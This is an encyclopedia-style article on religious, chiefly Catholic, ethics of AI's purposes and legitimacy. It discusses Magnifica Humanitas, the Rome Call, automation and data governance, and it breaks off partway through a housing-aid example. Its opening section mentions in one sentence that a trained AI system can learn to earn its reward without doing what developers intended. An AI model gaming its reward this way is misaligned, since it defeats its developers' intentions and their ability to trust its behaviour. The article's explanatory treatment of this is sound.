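# Religious ethics and the goals and legitimacy of AI development

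## What technical alignment leaves open, and how the churches came to the question

The religious ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what AI is for, who has the right to decide, and what moral standard they should use. The Catholic Church has worked out the most detailed position, stated most fully in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist writers have addressed the same questions and sometimes reached different answers. Much of the disagreement arises where the subject meets AI alignment, an engineering field.

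Technical alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals or follow the values its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment hard, because the system can learn to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Researchers therefore look for better ways to train, test and monitor such systems. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean agreement with the values of humanity at large, and that definition includes the religious questions.

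### A system that works as intended

Suppose an interior ministry wants to clear a backlog of asylum claims cheaply, so it buys a system that reads each file and interview transcript, predicts how the ministry's senior officers would rule, and issues the ruling. The system matches the officers' decisions in nearly every test case, has not picked up a shortcut such as refusing everyone from one country, and stops when an official tells it to. A woman whose claim it refuses can still object without alleging a malfunction. She may say that asylum exists to protect people in danger, and that the ministry is using it to empty a queue. She may also say that the ministry and its contractor had no right to decide her fate between themselves, or that, however rarely the system errs, no office should decide her case without a human being who hears her.

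Pope Francis took much the same view of asylum cases in January 2023. He told a delegation of religious leaders and technology executives that it is not acceptable to hand an algorithm "the decision on the life and fate of a human being". The remark appears in *AI Ethics* (2023), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He did not make his objection depend on how often the algorithm errs. Somebody who judges asylum procedures by their results has a serious reply, which is that if the software sends fewer people back to danger than tired officers do, more people will die if we insist on the officers. Improving the software would not settle this disagreement.

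The case raises three connected questions. The question of ends is what the system is for. The question of authority is who may legitimately decide that. Legitimacy is the rightful authority, as distinct from the power, to make decisions that bind or shape other people's lives. The question of framework is which morality should guide the decision. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A government that won an election on asylum policy has a better claim to choose than the firm that wrote the code, but it may still choose a bad end. People who all want the ministry to scrap the system may want it because of human rights law, because they distrust the error figures, or because they believe every applicant bears the image of God. They will disagree when a case comes up in which those reasons support different decisions.

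In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech of 30 October to a meeting on AI at the Vatican, Leo XIV said the decisive question is what AI should serve, and not simply what it can do. He also came close to the asylum case, warning that a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database may be reduced to a mere piece of data. But he said that we already know many of the ethical principles, and that the most urgent need is for institutions able to put them into practice. Someone whose principles differ from the pope's may doubt that we already know many of them.

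### Catholic social teaching

The principles he had in mind come from Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of teaching on society, economy and politics, which Church documents also call Social Doctrine. It began with *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists of his day, and he defended workers' associations and state protection of workers against those who would leave wages to the market. He held that a wage can be freely agreed and fully paid and still be unjust if a frugal worker cannot live on it. In both this case and the asylum case, an arrangement works as its makers intended but leaves a question of justice open.

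*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) studies how social media might embody Catholic principles. It describes the whole tradition of Catholic social teaching as aimed at social ills that technology causes, from the factory through the mass media and nuclear weapons to the internet. This is slightly exaggerated, since much of the teaching concerns property, wages and the state regardless of the technology involved. But the tradition's concern with technology helps explain why Catholic writers had a vocabulary ready when AI arrived.

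Five terms in that vocabulary matter most here. The common good is the set of social conditions that let all people and groups reach their fulfilment, rather than a sum of private benefits. A rise in total wealth therefore does not serve the common good if it deprives some group of what it needs to live well.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. Private property remains legitimate under it but carries duties to others, and an owner's right to exclude people weakens as those people's need grows.

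Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies should support smaller ones and leave them the decisions they can make themselves. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, chiefly with the state in mind, but one can make the same demand of a company whose software takes decisions away from a school or a hospital.

Solidarity is a lasting commitment to the good of others, especially those most in need. John Paul II insisted in 1987 that it is more than pity for people suffering far away, because it obliges people to act.

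Integral human development means developing every person and the whole person, including moral, social and spiritual life as well as income. Paul VI made it the central idea of a 1967 encyclical. By this standard, a country can grow richer while its people develop badly.

These five principles do not determine a policy, and Catholics who accept all of them still disagree about what to do. The principles can also conflict. For instance, solidarity with workers who lose their jobs may seem to call for a strong central authority, while subsidiarity is a reason to distrust one.

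How far an encyclical binds Catholics in such arguments is fairly settled. It is among the most authoritative documents a pope ordinarily issues, though popes do not normally use one to define a doctrine infallibly. The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) asked Catholics to give a pope's teaching a religious assent of mind and will even where he does not invoke infallibility. Theologians separate the moral principles in a social encyclical from its judgements about particular facts and policies. For example, it is a principle that nobody may treat a person as a mere instrument, but whether a given regulator would prevent such treatment is a judgement about institutions, and a Catholic may have good grounds to disagree with the pope about it.

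Popes since John XXIII in 1963 have often addressed their social encyclicals to non-Catholics as well as Catholics, though non-Catholics have no duty to assent to them. Leo XIV addresses *Magnifica Humanitas* to all people of good will, says Kim Daniels, who directs an institute on Catholic social thought, in Georgetown University's *Pope Leo XIV Laid Out His Vision for AI*. She expects policymakers to find it "less a set of directives than a set of questions". When Leo presented the letter, he said he was offering "a wisdom concerning the human", not technical answers, and did not wish to displace experts, as Catholic News Service reported in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. In the letter's introduction, he recalls that some of Leo XIII's contemporaries disputed the Church's authority to speak on worldly matters, and he replies that those who preach the Gospel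 cannot overlook the concrete lives of people.

### From the Minerva Dialogues to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Technology executives made the first approach to the Vatican about AI. According to News Public Trust, several of them asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to contact the Vatican at a 2016 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. One was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming," recalls Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official who attended the first gathering in Rome. This led to the Minerva Dialogues, small meetings between theologians, Church officials and people from Silicon Valley firms, including Google and LinkedIn. AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into AI ethics, dates the meetings from 2016. In *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the ethicist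 Brian Green, Tighe says these conversations first brought AI to the attention of people at the Vatican in a serious way.

The two sides did not always agree on what technology is for. At another Vatican meeting, in September 2019, Hoffman said he likes to put his money into businesses that "play to one or more of the seven deadly sins". Eric J. Lyman reported the remark in *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to ...* (2019). Hoffman's defence, which appears in North Star's *Digital barbarism*, is better than the remark itself. He argued that a product that has to reach billions of people must appeal to motives they already have. LinkedIn, on his account, appealed to greed, in the form of next year's salary, to help people work together better over a lifetime. Whether or not one accepts this argument, the disagreement is about ends, and it would remain even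 if every product worked perfectly.

The first joint text, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, followed on 28 February 2020. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, drew up and promoted this voluntary pledge. Its first signatories were academy president Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the FAO and Italy's then innovation minister, Paola Pisano. The text, which Religions for Peace Japan reprints in *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Its sponsors call the programme "algorethics", meaning ethics built into an algorithm from the start of its design.

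Most of the six principles concern how engineers build a system and who is accountable for it, and the ministry's asylum software could satisfy many of them. In the surrounding text, the signatories also address the purpose of AI. They ask for AI that does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its sole goal, and they propose a "duty of explanation" that would cover a system's purpose and objectives as well as its criteria for deciding. The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican body that Francis set up in 2021 and that now looks after the Call, says an organisation that wants to sign must make concrete commitments to apply the principles and must promote them in its own field.

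Other religions joined the Rome Call in stages. On 10 January 2023 Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, came to the Vatican for a joint signing by Jewish and Muslim leaders. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and leader of the Anglican Communion, added his name on 30 April 2024, as Vatican News reported in *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* (2024). The largest ceremony, in Hiroshima that July, brought together eleven world religions and added sixteen signatories. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the Eastern religions that took part. The Japanese organisers' version of the release adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism but omits Zoroastrianism.

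Both versions cite a finding that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religion, and infer that the Call now represents most people on the planet. The inference is weak, because a leader's signature is evidence only of what the leader accepts, and few of those believers can have heard of the document. Father Andrea Ciucci, who helped to organise the event, made a more modest case to Religion News Service. He said that if the religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they can all sit at a table to do something for the betterment of humanity. On the question of framework, the Hiroshima signatories agreed on a text without addressing their deeper reasons for accepting it.

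Cisco also signed the Rome Call in April 2024, followed by Qualcomm in June 2025 and Salesforce on 27 October 2025. The RenAIssance Foundation's announcement, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as technology leaders that had signed earlier. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which build the strongest models.

Francis meanwhile took the subject to heads of government when he spoke on AI at the 14 June 2024 summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. He was the first pope to address a G7 summit, according to Conwill and colleagues. On 28 January 2025, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on the relation between artificial and human intelligence. Francis approved the note, which carries less authority than an encyclical.

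Francis died that April. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Two days later he told them he had chosen it mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question of the first great industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*. He thought the Church now had to respond to another such revolution and to developments in AI.

On 12 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a study group called the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a dicastery is a Vatican department). *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, dates the public announcement to 16 May. The commission coordinates the Holy See's work on AI, including the Church's own use of it, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Representatives of four dicasteries and three pontifical academies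 held its first meeting on 17 June, according to the same dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May, between the approval and the announcement. The Holy See Press Office released the text on 25 May and pointed out in *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Leo presented the encyclical in person that day, on a panel that included Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In its five chapters and 82 pages, Leo sets out a view of progress and gives one paragraph to alignment itself.

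In July the Vatican held a three-day summit on the security risks of AI. On the last day, July 16, experts signed the Rome Declaration, which concerns limits on AI and nuclear arms (Catholic World Report, *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, 2026). It is separate from the Rome Call, the 2020 pledge with a similar name.

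## The Catholic view of what AI should be for

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV makes human dignity the criterion for directing technical progress, and a system that works as intended can still fail to meet it. Suppose a video service uses software to choose clips that will keep each viewer watching, and the software does this reliably, legally and without showing forbidden material. In a passage quoted in the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026), Leo complains that companies often design platforms "to capture users' time and attention", exploiting people's weaknesses and undermining their inner freedom. If he is right about services like this one, the fault lies in the company's goal, and better alignment with it would only help the software pursue it.

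### Why technology is not neutral

Leo agrees that people can turn AI to good or bad ends, but he denies that any technology is neutral in practice. Before a system reaches its first user, someone has decided to pay for it, chosen the data and settled what will count as success. People often object that technology is neutral and that we should judge whoever uses it, since a knife can cut bread or a throat. But a company that builds an AI system makes far more of these choices than a knife maker does, and most of its users never learn what they were.

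*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, contains an earlier version of the argument. According to the note, technological products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them, and some strengthen unjust relations of power. We should therefore evaluate an application's purpose, the means it uses and the view of the human being built into it. The ministry's asylum software, for instance, has such a view built in because it treats the applicant as the contents of a file.

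Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that Leo's reasoning isn't specific to AI. In *RTMH*, his commentary on the encyclical, he writes that one could say the same of a telephone, an abacus or a law, and he thinks Leo comes dangerously close to arguing against information or intelligence as such. He is right that the argument is general, and Catholic teachers used much the same one about factories. Its generality is a problem only when somebody uses it to justify special rules for AI, which would need a further premise about how AI differs from earlier machines.

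Mowshowitz rejects most of Leo's economics but agrees with his underlying point that people can steer AI and should not leave its direction purely to market incentives and strategic pressures. One of Mowshowitz's own examples even supports Leo. He argues that American colleges gave poor students fewer chances when they set aside the SAT, a standardised admissions test, in the name of equality, and that anyone who wants an algorithm to favour people in need should build a better algorithm. Even if he is right, the example supports Leo because somebody must first decide that the algorithm ought to favour them.

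The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said at the Vatican launch that the popes' encyclicals also contain a positive story about technology. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican describes technical skill as a way for men and women to collaborate with God in perfecting creation. It expects AI to bring useful innovations in farming and education, and to help organisations find people in need.

### The technocratic paradigm

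Leo says people now judge the purposes of technology mostly by efficiency, control and profit. Pope Francis (2015) described this habit in *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment. He called it the technocratic paradigm, in which these three standards alone decide personal, social and economic questions. Leo adopts both the term and the diagnosis.

The important word in the definition is "alone", since nobody objects to an efficient tool. Suppose a hospital buys software to help nurses record their visits. Over time, the managers start judging nurses by what the software records, and later they stop paying for ten minutes of talk at the bedside because the software has no field for it. They have made the tool their standard of good nursing, though they may never have believed the talk was worthless.

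The idea is about a century old. Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and theologian, worried that modern people take every increase in power for progress, while their sense of responsibility and conscience fail to keep up. Francis quotes his remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well", according to Eureka Street, an Australian Jesuit magazine. Roberts, in a talk on Guardini's influence, also traces to him Francis's love for the world in its helplessness and vulnerability, so Guardini should not be read as merely nostalgic.

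Paul VI made a similar point to the FAO in 1970, warning that the most extraordinary scientific advances and economic growth "will definitively turn against man" unless moral and social progress accompanies them. Pope Francis quotes this sentence near the start of *Laudato Si'*. Paul VI also gave Leo the distinction between having more, as a country does when its income or technical capacity rises, and being more, as its people are when they grow in knowledge, friendship, justice and faith. Paul VI saw value in having more, and wrote in his 1967 encyclical that people want to do, know and have more in order to be more. Leo complains that we can go on having more and call it progress without asking whether anyone has become more.

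In a 2009 passage reproduced by csteconomics in *Technocratic Paradigms in Recent Encyclicals*, Benedict XVI also worried that technology might replace the old ideologies and become an "ideological power" itself. People would then judge every situation from within a technical outlook and could no longer find any meaning that they had not produced themselves.

Michael Hanby, in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm*, thinks that accepting this requires a good deal of theology. He traces the problem to a failure to grasp that human beings are creatures, after which nature becomes an instrument and the world a "mere environment". If he is right, no improvement in what managers measure will solve the problem, and a person who does not believe in a creator will have trouble even describing it.

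But Leo's case about AI needs only the premise that some goods matter besides efficiency, control and profit. An economist may reply that hardly anyone judges by those three alone, and that prices already reflect what people care about, because people pay for it. This reply is stronger for video subscriptions than for hospitals, because prices reflect what people are able to pay for, and the patient who most wants company may have no say in the hospital's contract.

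Leo sets out his own standard in paragraph 85, where he says technology is good when it helps people become more humane and more fraternal while respecting the earth and future generations. Paolo Carozza, a law professor who co-chairs the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, rephrased this standard in the National Catholic Register as a question for anyone with power over AI: does it help people and communities become more humane, just and participatory, or does it foster exclusion, control and inequality?

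This standard is loose. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI does good when it helps people form genuine connections and harm when it replaces them. By that standard, a chatbot that a lonely widower talks to every evening passes if it gets him to ring his daughter and fails if he stops ringing her. But if he has no daughter and would otherwise have no one to talk to, it is not obvious what Leo's standard implies. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who builds Catholic AI products, told the Register that Leo had given developers a better metric for progress, based on care for others. "Metric" seems too strong a word, since nobody has explained how to measure it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Leo calls in the encyclical for better measures than gross domestic product without proposing one. The standard does rule some things out, and because of it the video service's engineers have to answer a question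 they would not otherwise have faced.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo illustrates the choice between the two standards with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, people who share one language settle on a plain and start building a city with a tower that will reach the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered, but God confuses their language and scatters them. The other project is the rebuilding of Jerusalem in the fifth century BC under Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court. Households and guilds each repaired a stretch of the city wall, often the one opposite their own homes.

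Leo uses Babel to represent uniformity and the pursuit of power, and in the last chapter he applies the image to the race for supremacy in powerful technologies. Jerusalem represents people with different tasks and voices who together restore what has collapsed. In *A Boomer, But An Augustinian*, published in First Things, Jacob Phillips reads Leo as saying that the technocratic paradigm is today's Babel.

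Mowshowitz likes the Jerusalem image but says that the Babel one does not match Genesis. He cannot tell whether the tower's supposed fault was that it had too much central planning, that it threatened God, or that it simply did not work, and he questions why it is called dehumanising. He has a point about the text. The builders in Genesis oppress nobody, and God is concerned that, with one language, nothing they plan will be impossible for them.

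After readers wrote to him, Mowshowitz added a note accepting that Leo was probably using Augustine's reading of Babel. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine divides humanity into two cities, one formed by love of self to the point of contempt for God, the other by love of God to the point of contempt for self. He reads the tower as a work of pride. Leo belongs to the Augustinian order and would have known this reading well. On this reading, Babel is condemned for what its builders love, and the tower would be no better if it stood. A later Jewish legend comes closer to Leo's charge of dehumanisation. In it, the builders took no notice when a man fell from the tower, but sat down and wept when a brick fell.

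Mowshowitz grants that Augustine helps, and suggests a secular version in which the common good opposes selfishness. He still asks which way of building works. This is a fair question because people with good motives can build badly. Nehemiah is also an awkward hero for a lesson about diversity and local effort, since he had a commission from the Persian king and timber from the royal forest, and he told the neighbouring peoples that they had no share in Jerusalem. Later he attacked marriages to foreign women. A better episode for Leo's purpose comes midway through the book, when Nehemiah makes the nobles return the fields they had taken from their debtors.

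### Human intelligence as embodied and relational

Whether a technology makes people more humane depends on what people are, and *Antiqua et Nova* is more useful on that question than the images. Computer scientists usually define intelligence by function. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Vatican objects that under this definition only the responses count, regardless of how the machine produced them. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

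The note borrows a distinction from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. *Ratio* is reasoning from one step to the next, and *intellectus* is grasping a truth directly, as when a student who has checked every line of a proof finally sees why it works. Both are functions of one intelligence, and in ordinary life neither works without a body. The note holds that spirit and matter together form a single human nature, and it rejects the picture of the soul as a core inside a bodily shell. A person's knowledge therefore grows through sensation, emotion and a particular history.

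Human intelligence also grows as we learn with and from other people. The Vatican gives the examples of an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others cannot, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People can also learn from an illness, an embrace after a quarrel, or a sunset. The Vatican concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

Philosophers who define a mind by what it does will reply that the Vatican has only chosen a wider definition of intelligence. But the Vatican's account of human intelligence is useful even if Leo is wrong about what machines lack. If we equate intelligence with performing tasks, we will be tempted to value people by the tasks they can perform, and to value an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a confused old man less. The Vatican grounds their worth in their creation in the image of God, which does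 not vary with skill, so the argument would hold even if a machine outdid everybody at everything. People who do not believe in God need some other basis for equal worth, and the note treats the tradition of human rights as common ground between them and the Church.

### Transhumanism and human limits

Leo objects to transhumanism because of the same view of the person. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and posthumanists look forward to merging them with machines. Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist in Rome, told the National Catholic Register that transhumanist thinking shapes how some very influential figures in the industry approach AI. So Leo is arguing with people who help set the industry's goals.

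He argues that once we treat human beings as things to upgrade, some will count as better than others, and the vulnerable will fall behind. Rowlands quoted his warning that such ideologies "give rise to new dependencies, exclusions, manipulations and inequalities". He would rather measure a civilisation by the care it can offer.

He also argues that people who see incapacity, illness and old age only as defects to correct have missed that we flourish "not despite our limitations, but often through them". A woman who nurses her dying father may learn a patience she would not have found otherwise, and he may learn to accept help. An essay in The Immanent Frame, a website on religion and public life, makes a similar point when it says that "you cannot optimize your way to love". Rowlands said that limits are part of how we learn compassion, generosity and healthy interdependence. Phillips goes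 further and says that we should cherish and protect our limitations.

Mowshowitz is appalled by these paragraphs. He reads Leo as telling people not to try to eliminate suffering or its causes, and he invokes "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps the gifted to keep everyone equal. A plainer version of the objection is that a child with malaria gains nothing from anyone's reflections on finitude, and if AI could help end the disease, praise of human weakness gives healthy people a reason not to hurry. Suffering does sometimes make people kinder, but that does not justify preserving it.

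In the same passage, Leo says that it is right to seek to relieve suffering, so it would be unfair to cite him against a malaria vaccine. He opposes the belief that a life with limits is a failed life. *Antiqua et Nova* is even warmer about technology and invites Christians to rejoice that it has remedied "countless evils".

This reply works well for malaria but less well for ageing. A drug that slowed ageing would relieve enormous suffering, and it is also what many transhumanists want. The usual line between curing an illness and improving on nature is hard to maintain, because a vaccine already gives the body a resistance it did not have. The worry about equality does not settle the matter either. Rich people often get a treatment first, which is a reason to spread it quickly but not obviously a reason to do without it.

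The religious premise matters a great deal here. Mowshowitz finds it ironic that a pope who promises the faithful eternal heaven should say that finitude does not diminish us. Baggot's reading suggests an answer. Christians also want more than this life offers, he says, but they hope to receive it as a share in God's own nature, and extending earthly life indefinitely would be settling for too little by comparison. This hope makes it easier to be patient with human limits, but someone who thinks that death is the end has much less reason to accept the limits that medicine could remove.

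### Automation that works

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 clerks to settle claims, at £30,000 a year each, and buys an AI system that lets 100 of them do all the work. The company saves £9 million a year in wages, pays £3 million for the system, and earns an extra £4 million by settling claims faster, for a net gain of £10 million. The 300 clerks who leave lose at most £9 million in total, and less if some find other jobs. A government could tax the company enough to replace all they lost and still leave the company better off than before. Many economists would call that an improvement, provided that the government actually compensated the clerks.

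Leo would not be satisfied, because in the encyclical's fourth chapter he treats work as part of a person's dignity and financial aid as an emergency measure that cannot replace it. Pope Francis took the same view in *Laudato Si'*, where he also criticised firms for cutting costs by replacing workers with machines. Much of this reasoning comes from John Paul II, who wrote in 1981 that work gets its value first from the person who does it and only then from what it produces. A clerk who settles claims learns a trade, has colleagues, and supports a family by doing something that other people need, and the government's cheque replaces only the wage. Leo also worries about the young, for whom he thinks insecure work is devastating, and about families that depend on a steady job.

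He welcomes the automation of menial tasks and says that there are no easy solutions. He does not want to preserve every job at any cost, so the insurer would not have to keep all 400 clerks. But he does want firms to give priority to creating and protecting jobs now, before the jobs have gone. The insurer might use the system for data entry, train clerks to handle disputed claims, and let the staff shrink as people retire. It would also have to think about the people who stay, because automation can leave workers with duller tasks that need less skill.

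The company's figures leave out another group of workers, the people who label data and screen disturbing material for chatbots. The philosopher Steven Umbrello told the National Catholic Register that they are mostly young women in the Global South, who work for hours, "often for pennies". He was surprised and glad that Leo had mentioned them. An insurer that wanted to meet Leo's standard would have to ask who trained its system and what terms they worked under.

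Leo asks more of states, which he wants to direct investment and opportunity towards the poor, protect the continuity and quality of employment, and match the gains from innovation with spending on skills, infrastructure and essential services. Taxes and social protection are part of this programme, but he would rather shape the economy as it operates than compensate the losers afterwards.

Mowshowitz thinks Leo has this backwards. He writes that forcing such aims on the economy is "vastly more destructive than primarily using redistribution" and, at scale, economic suicide. He blames job protection for helping to cripple Europe and doubts that it did much for family formation. He gives no figures, but one can fill in the reasoning. If the insurer has to keep clerks it does not need, premiums stay high, including for poor customers. Companies that cannot easily dismiss people hesitate to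 hire, which hurts the unemployed, who are usually poorer than people with jobs. Transfers also reach people whom employment policy cannot help, such as those too ill to work.

Lost growth adds up over time. After 35 years, an economy that grows by 1 percent a year will be about 30 percent smaller than if it had grown by 2 percent, and its government will have that much less to share out. Mowshowitz also disputes Leo's claim that the gap between nations is widening, arguing that global inequality has been falling steadily for a while.

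The argument about hiring is right that strict dismissal rules tend to slow hiring as well as firing. It is much less clear whether they raise unemployment overall, and several European countries with strong job protection are among the richest in the world, so "economic suicide" is an overstatement. The case for redistribution also assumes that redistribution happens. In the insurance example, a parliament would have to approve the £9 million every year for people who can no longer threaten to strike, and if it stopped doing so, the clerks would lose the payments as well as their wages.

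Some evidence supports Leo's view of work itself. People who lose their jobs tend to become unhappier than the loss of income alone would predict. Part of this unhappiness may come from living among neighbours who expect every adult to have a job. If so, customs could change, and cash payments might then do more good than they do now. Leo would be unlikely to accept this, because he thinks people need work by nature, and a survey of how they feel cannot show whether he is right. A Catholic economist could agree with him about the need for work but reject his policies, perhaps because she thinks wage subsidies and a fast-growing economy would give more poor people decent work than job protection would.

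Both sides in this argument assume there will be enough useful jobs to protect or replace. Mowshowitz expects AI to become far more capable than Leo does, so he thinks Leo is right to worry about the threat to work. If most paid jobs disappeared, financial aid could no longer be reserved for emergencies, and asking firms to preserve employment would achieve little. Leo's reasons for valuing work would still apply to raising children, teaching and caring for the sick, much of which people already do without pay.

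## The Catholic view of who may decide

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo separates the question of who may decide the purpose of AI from the question of what that purpose should be. A company could accept everything he says about the purpose and still have no right to choose it for other people. He argues that a few private firms now make decisions that people used to expect from governments, and that being able to make those decisions does not give the firms the right to make them.

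### Power without a mandate

Leo says in paragraphs 5 and 95 that control over data, computing power and platforms has passed from states to a small number of companies, many of which work across borders. The constitutional scholars Tapia and Welikala argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* that this exposes a weakness in modern constitutional thinking, which has mostly assumed that the main threat to rights comes from the state. A woman can go to court if a ministry bans her from publishing her views, and make it name the law that allows the ban. But if a platform's software stops showing her posts to others, she may never find out, and in many countries her right to free speech does not bind a private company.

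In August 2026, Pope Leo told a network of Catholic legislators that there is "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). The Martens Centre, a Christian-democratic think tank, points out in its commentary *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that political power is at least formally visible. People who depend on algorithms may become passive users without noticing that anyone has power over them.

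Leo concludes in paragraph 110 that technical power does not by itself give anyone a right to govern. Engineers who build asylum software for a ministry may understand it better than anyone else, but this doesn't entitle them to decide who gets asylum. Similarly, a surgeon may know best which operation a patient needs but must still get the patient's consent.

A defender of the companies can answer that they sell a product rather than govern anybody, and that a customer who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that Leo is factually wrong about "new monopolies". It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have done well without the private data that Google, Meta and Alibaba hold. It also says that Amazon, Google, Microsoft,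 IBM and Oracle all compete to rent out computing power, and that even the chip maker Nvidia has rivals.

ITIF is right that "monopoly" is the wrong word for most of this market, but competition protects the buyers of a system rather than the people it is used on. The ministry can choose among several suppliers of asylum software, while the woman whose claim it refuses has no say, however many suppliers compete. The companies' defence works for a person who picks a chatbot to plan a holiday, but it is much weaker where people have to live with a system somebody else picked.

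### The principles as tests of legitimacy

Leo therefore wants anyone with power over AI, whether a firm or a government, to meet conditions that he takes from the principles of Catholic social teaching (paragraphs 96, 108 and 109).

For data, Leo relies on the common good and the universal destination of goods. A company can learn very little from one patient's scan, but a hundred thousand scans may let it detect a cancer early, and neither the patients nor the company could have produced that knowledge alone. Leo calls health and genetic data "the new rare earths of power", and he wants communities to share in managing data instead of leaving it to whoever collected it. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he also wants individuals to decide how others use data about them, and for whose benefit.

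These two aims can conflict. If every patient can withdraw a scan at any time, the collection may have too few scans from the groups who most distrust hospitals, and the software will work worse for them. But if a board can refuse withdrawals, patients do not regain the control that Leo wants for them. One compromise would be a trust in which patients' representatives approve each use and individuals can opt out of commercial uses.

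The universal destination of goods also supports wider access to the models themselves and to the education people need to use them. A village school gains little from a free tutoring model if its teachers can't tell when the model is wrong. A company that has spent heavily on training a model may still charge for it, but a high price would be harder to defend for a model that diagnoses tuberculosis than for one that edits photographs.

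Leo's use of subsidiarity is the most specific. He says communities should be able to make choices and corrections, not merely oversee a system after others have set the standards. A commentary in The Catholic Herald (2026) says each community should "exercise real causality". A parents' council does not do this if it can report faults in a school's marking software but had no part in deciding what counts as a good essay.

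Leo appeals to solidarity when he asks us to recognise the hidden data workers, and to justice when he questions who gets to train the models and who is "merely subjected to them". Very few companies and governments can afford to train the strongest models, so most countries have to take what those few offer. In his August speech, he warned that innovation could become a means of "ideological or economic colonialism", with poorer countries depending on richer ones for the technology.

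A government can fail these tests as badly as a firm can. A dictator who seized his country's data centres would end private control of them without giving anyone else a say.

Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) argues from the left that Leo identifies structural injustices clearly but is much vaguer about who could confront them. Pope Francis, by contrast, tried to strengthen labour unions and popular movements. This is a serious criticism, because a company has little reason to share its data with a community that cannot strike, sue or vote against it. In August Leo called for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. Most of these depend on governments, but a week later he said that states struggle to oversee AI because a few large companies hold so much of it, according to MercoPress' *The Pope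 says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### A city ranks applicants for housing aid

A city can pay part of the rent for 600 households next year, and 2,400 apply. Until now, caseworkers have read the files and chosen. A company offers a model that ranks applicants by their estimated risk of losing their homes within twelve months. The city tests both methods on files from a year before the aid existed. Of the 600 households the caseworkers pick, 300 had lost their homes. Of the 600 the model picks, 390 had. If the payments always prevent the loss, using the model would keep 90 more households in their homes each year, and anyone who wants to stop the city from using it needs a good reason.

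The council should first find out what the model counts as losing a home. The company trained it on court records of evictions because these were easy to get. A family that left its flat before the landlord went to court, and now sleeps in a cousin's living room, does not appear in those records, so the model ranks such families too low. The city's trial has the same flaw if it also counted only evictions. This is a grave fault by the standard of the common good, because a whole group may go without help it needs. It is also a fault of authority, because an engineer, in choosing the training data, made the political choice to put people facing eviction ahead of people sleeping on sofas.

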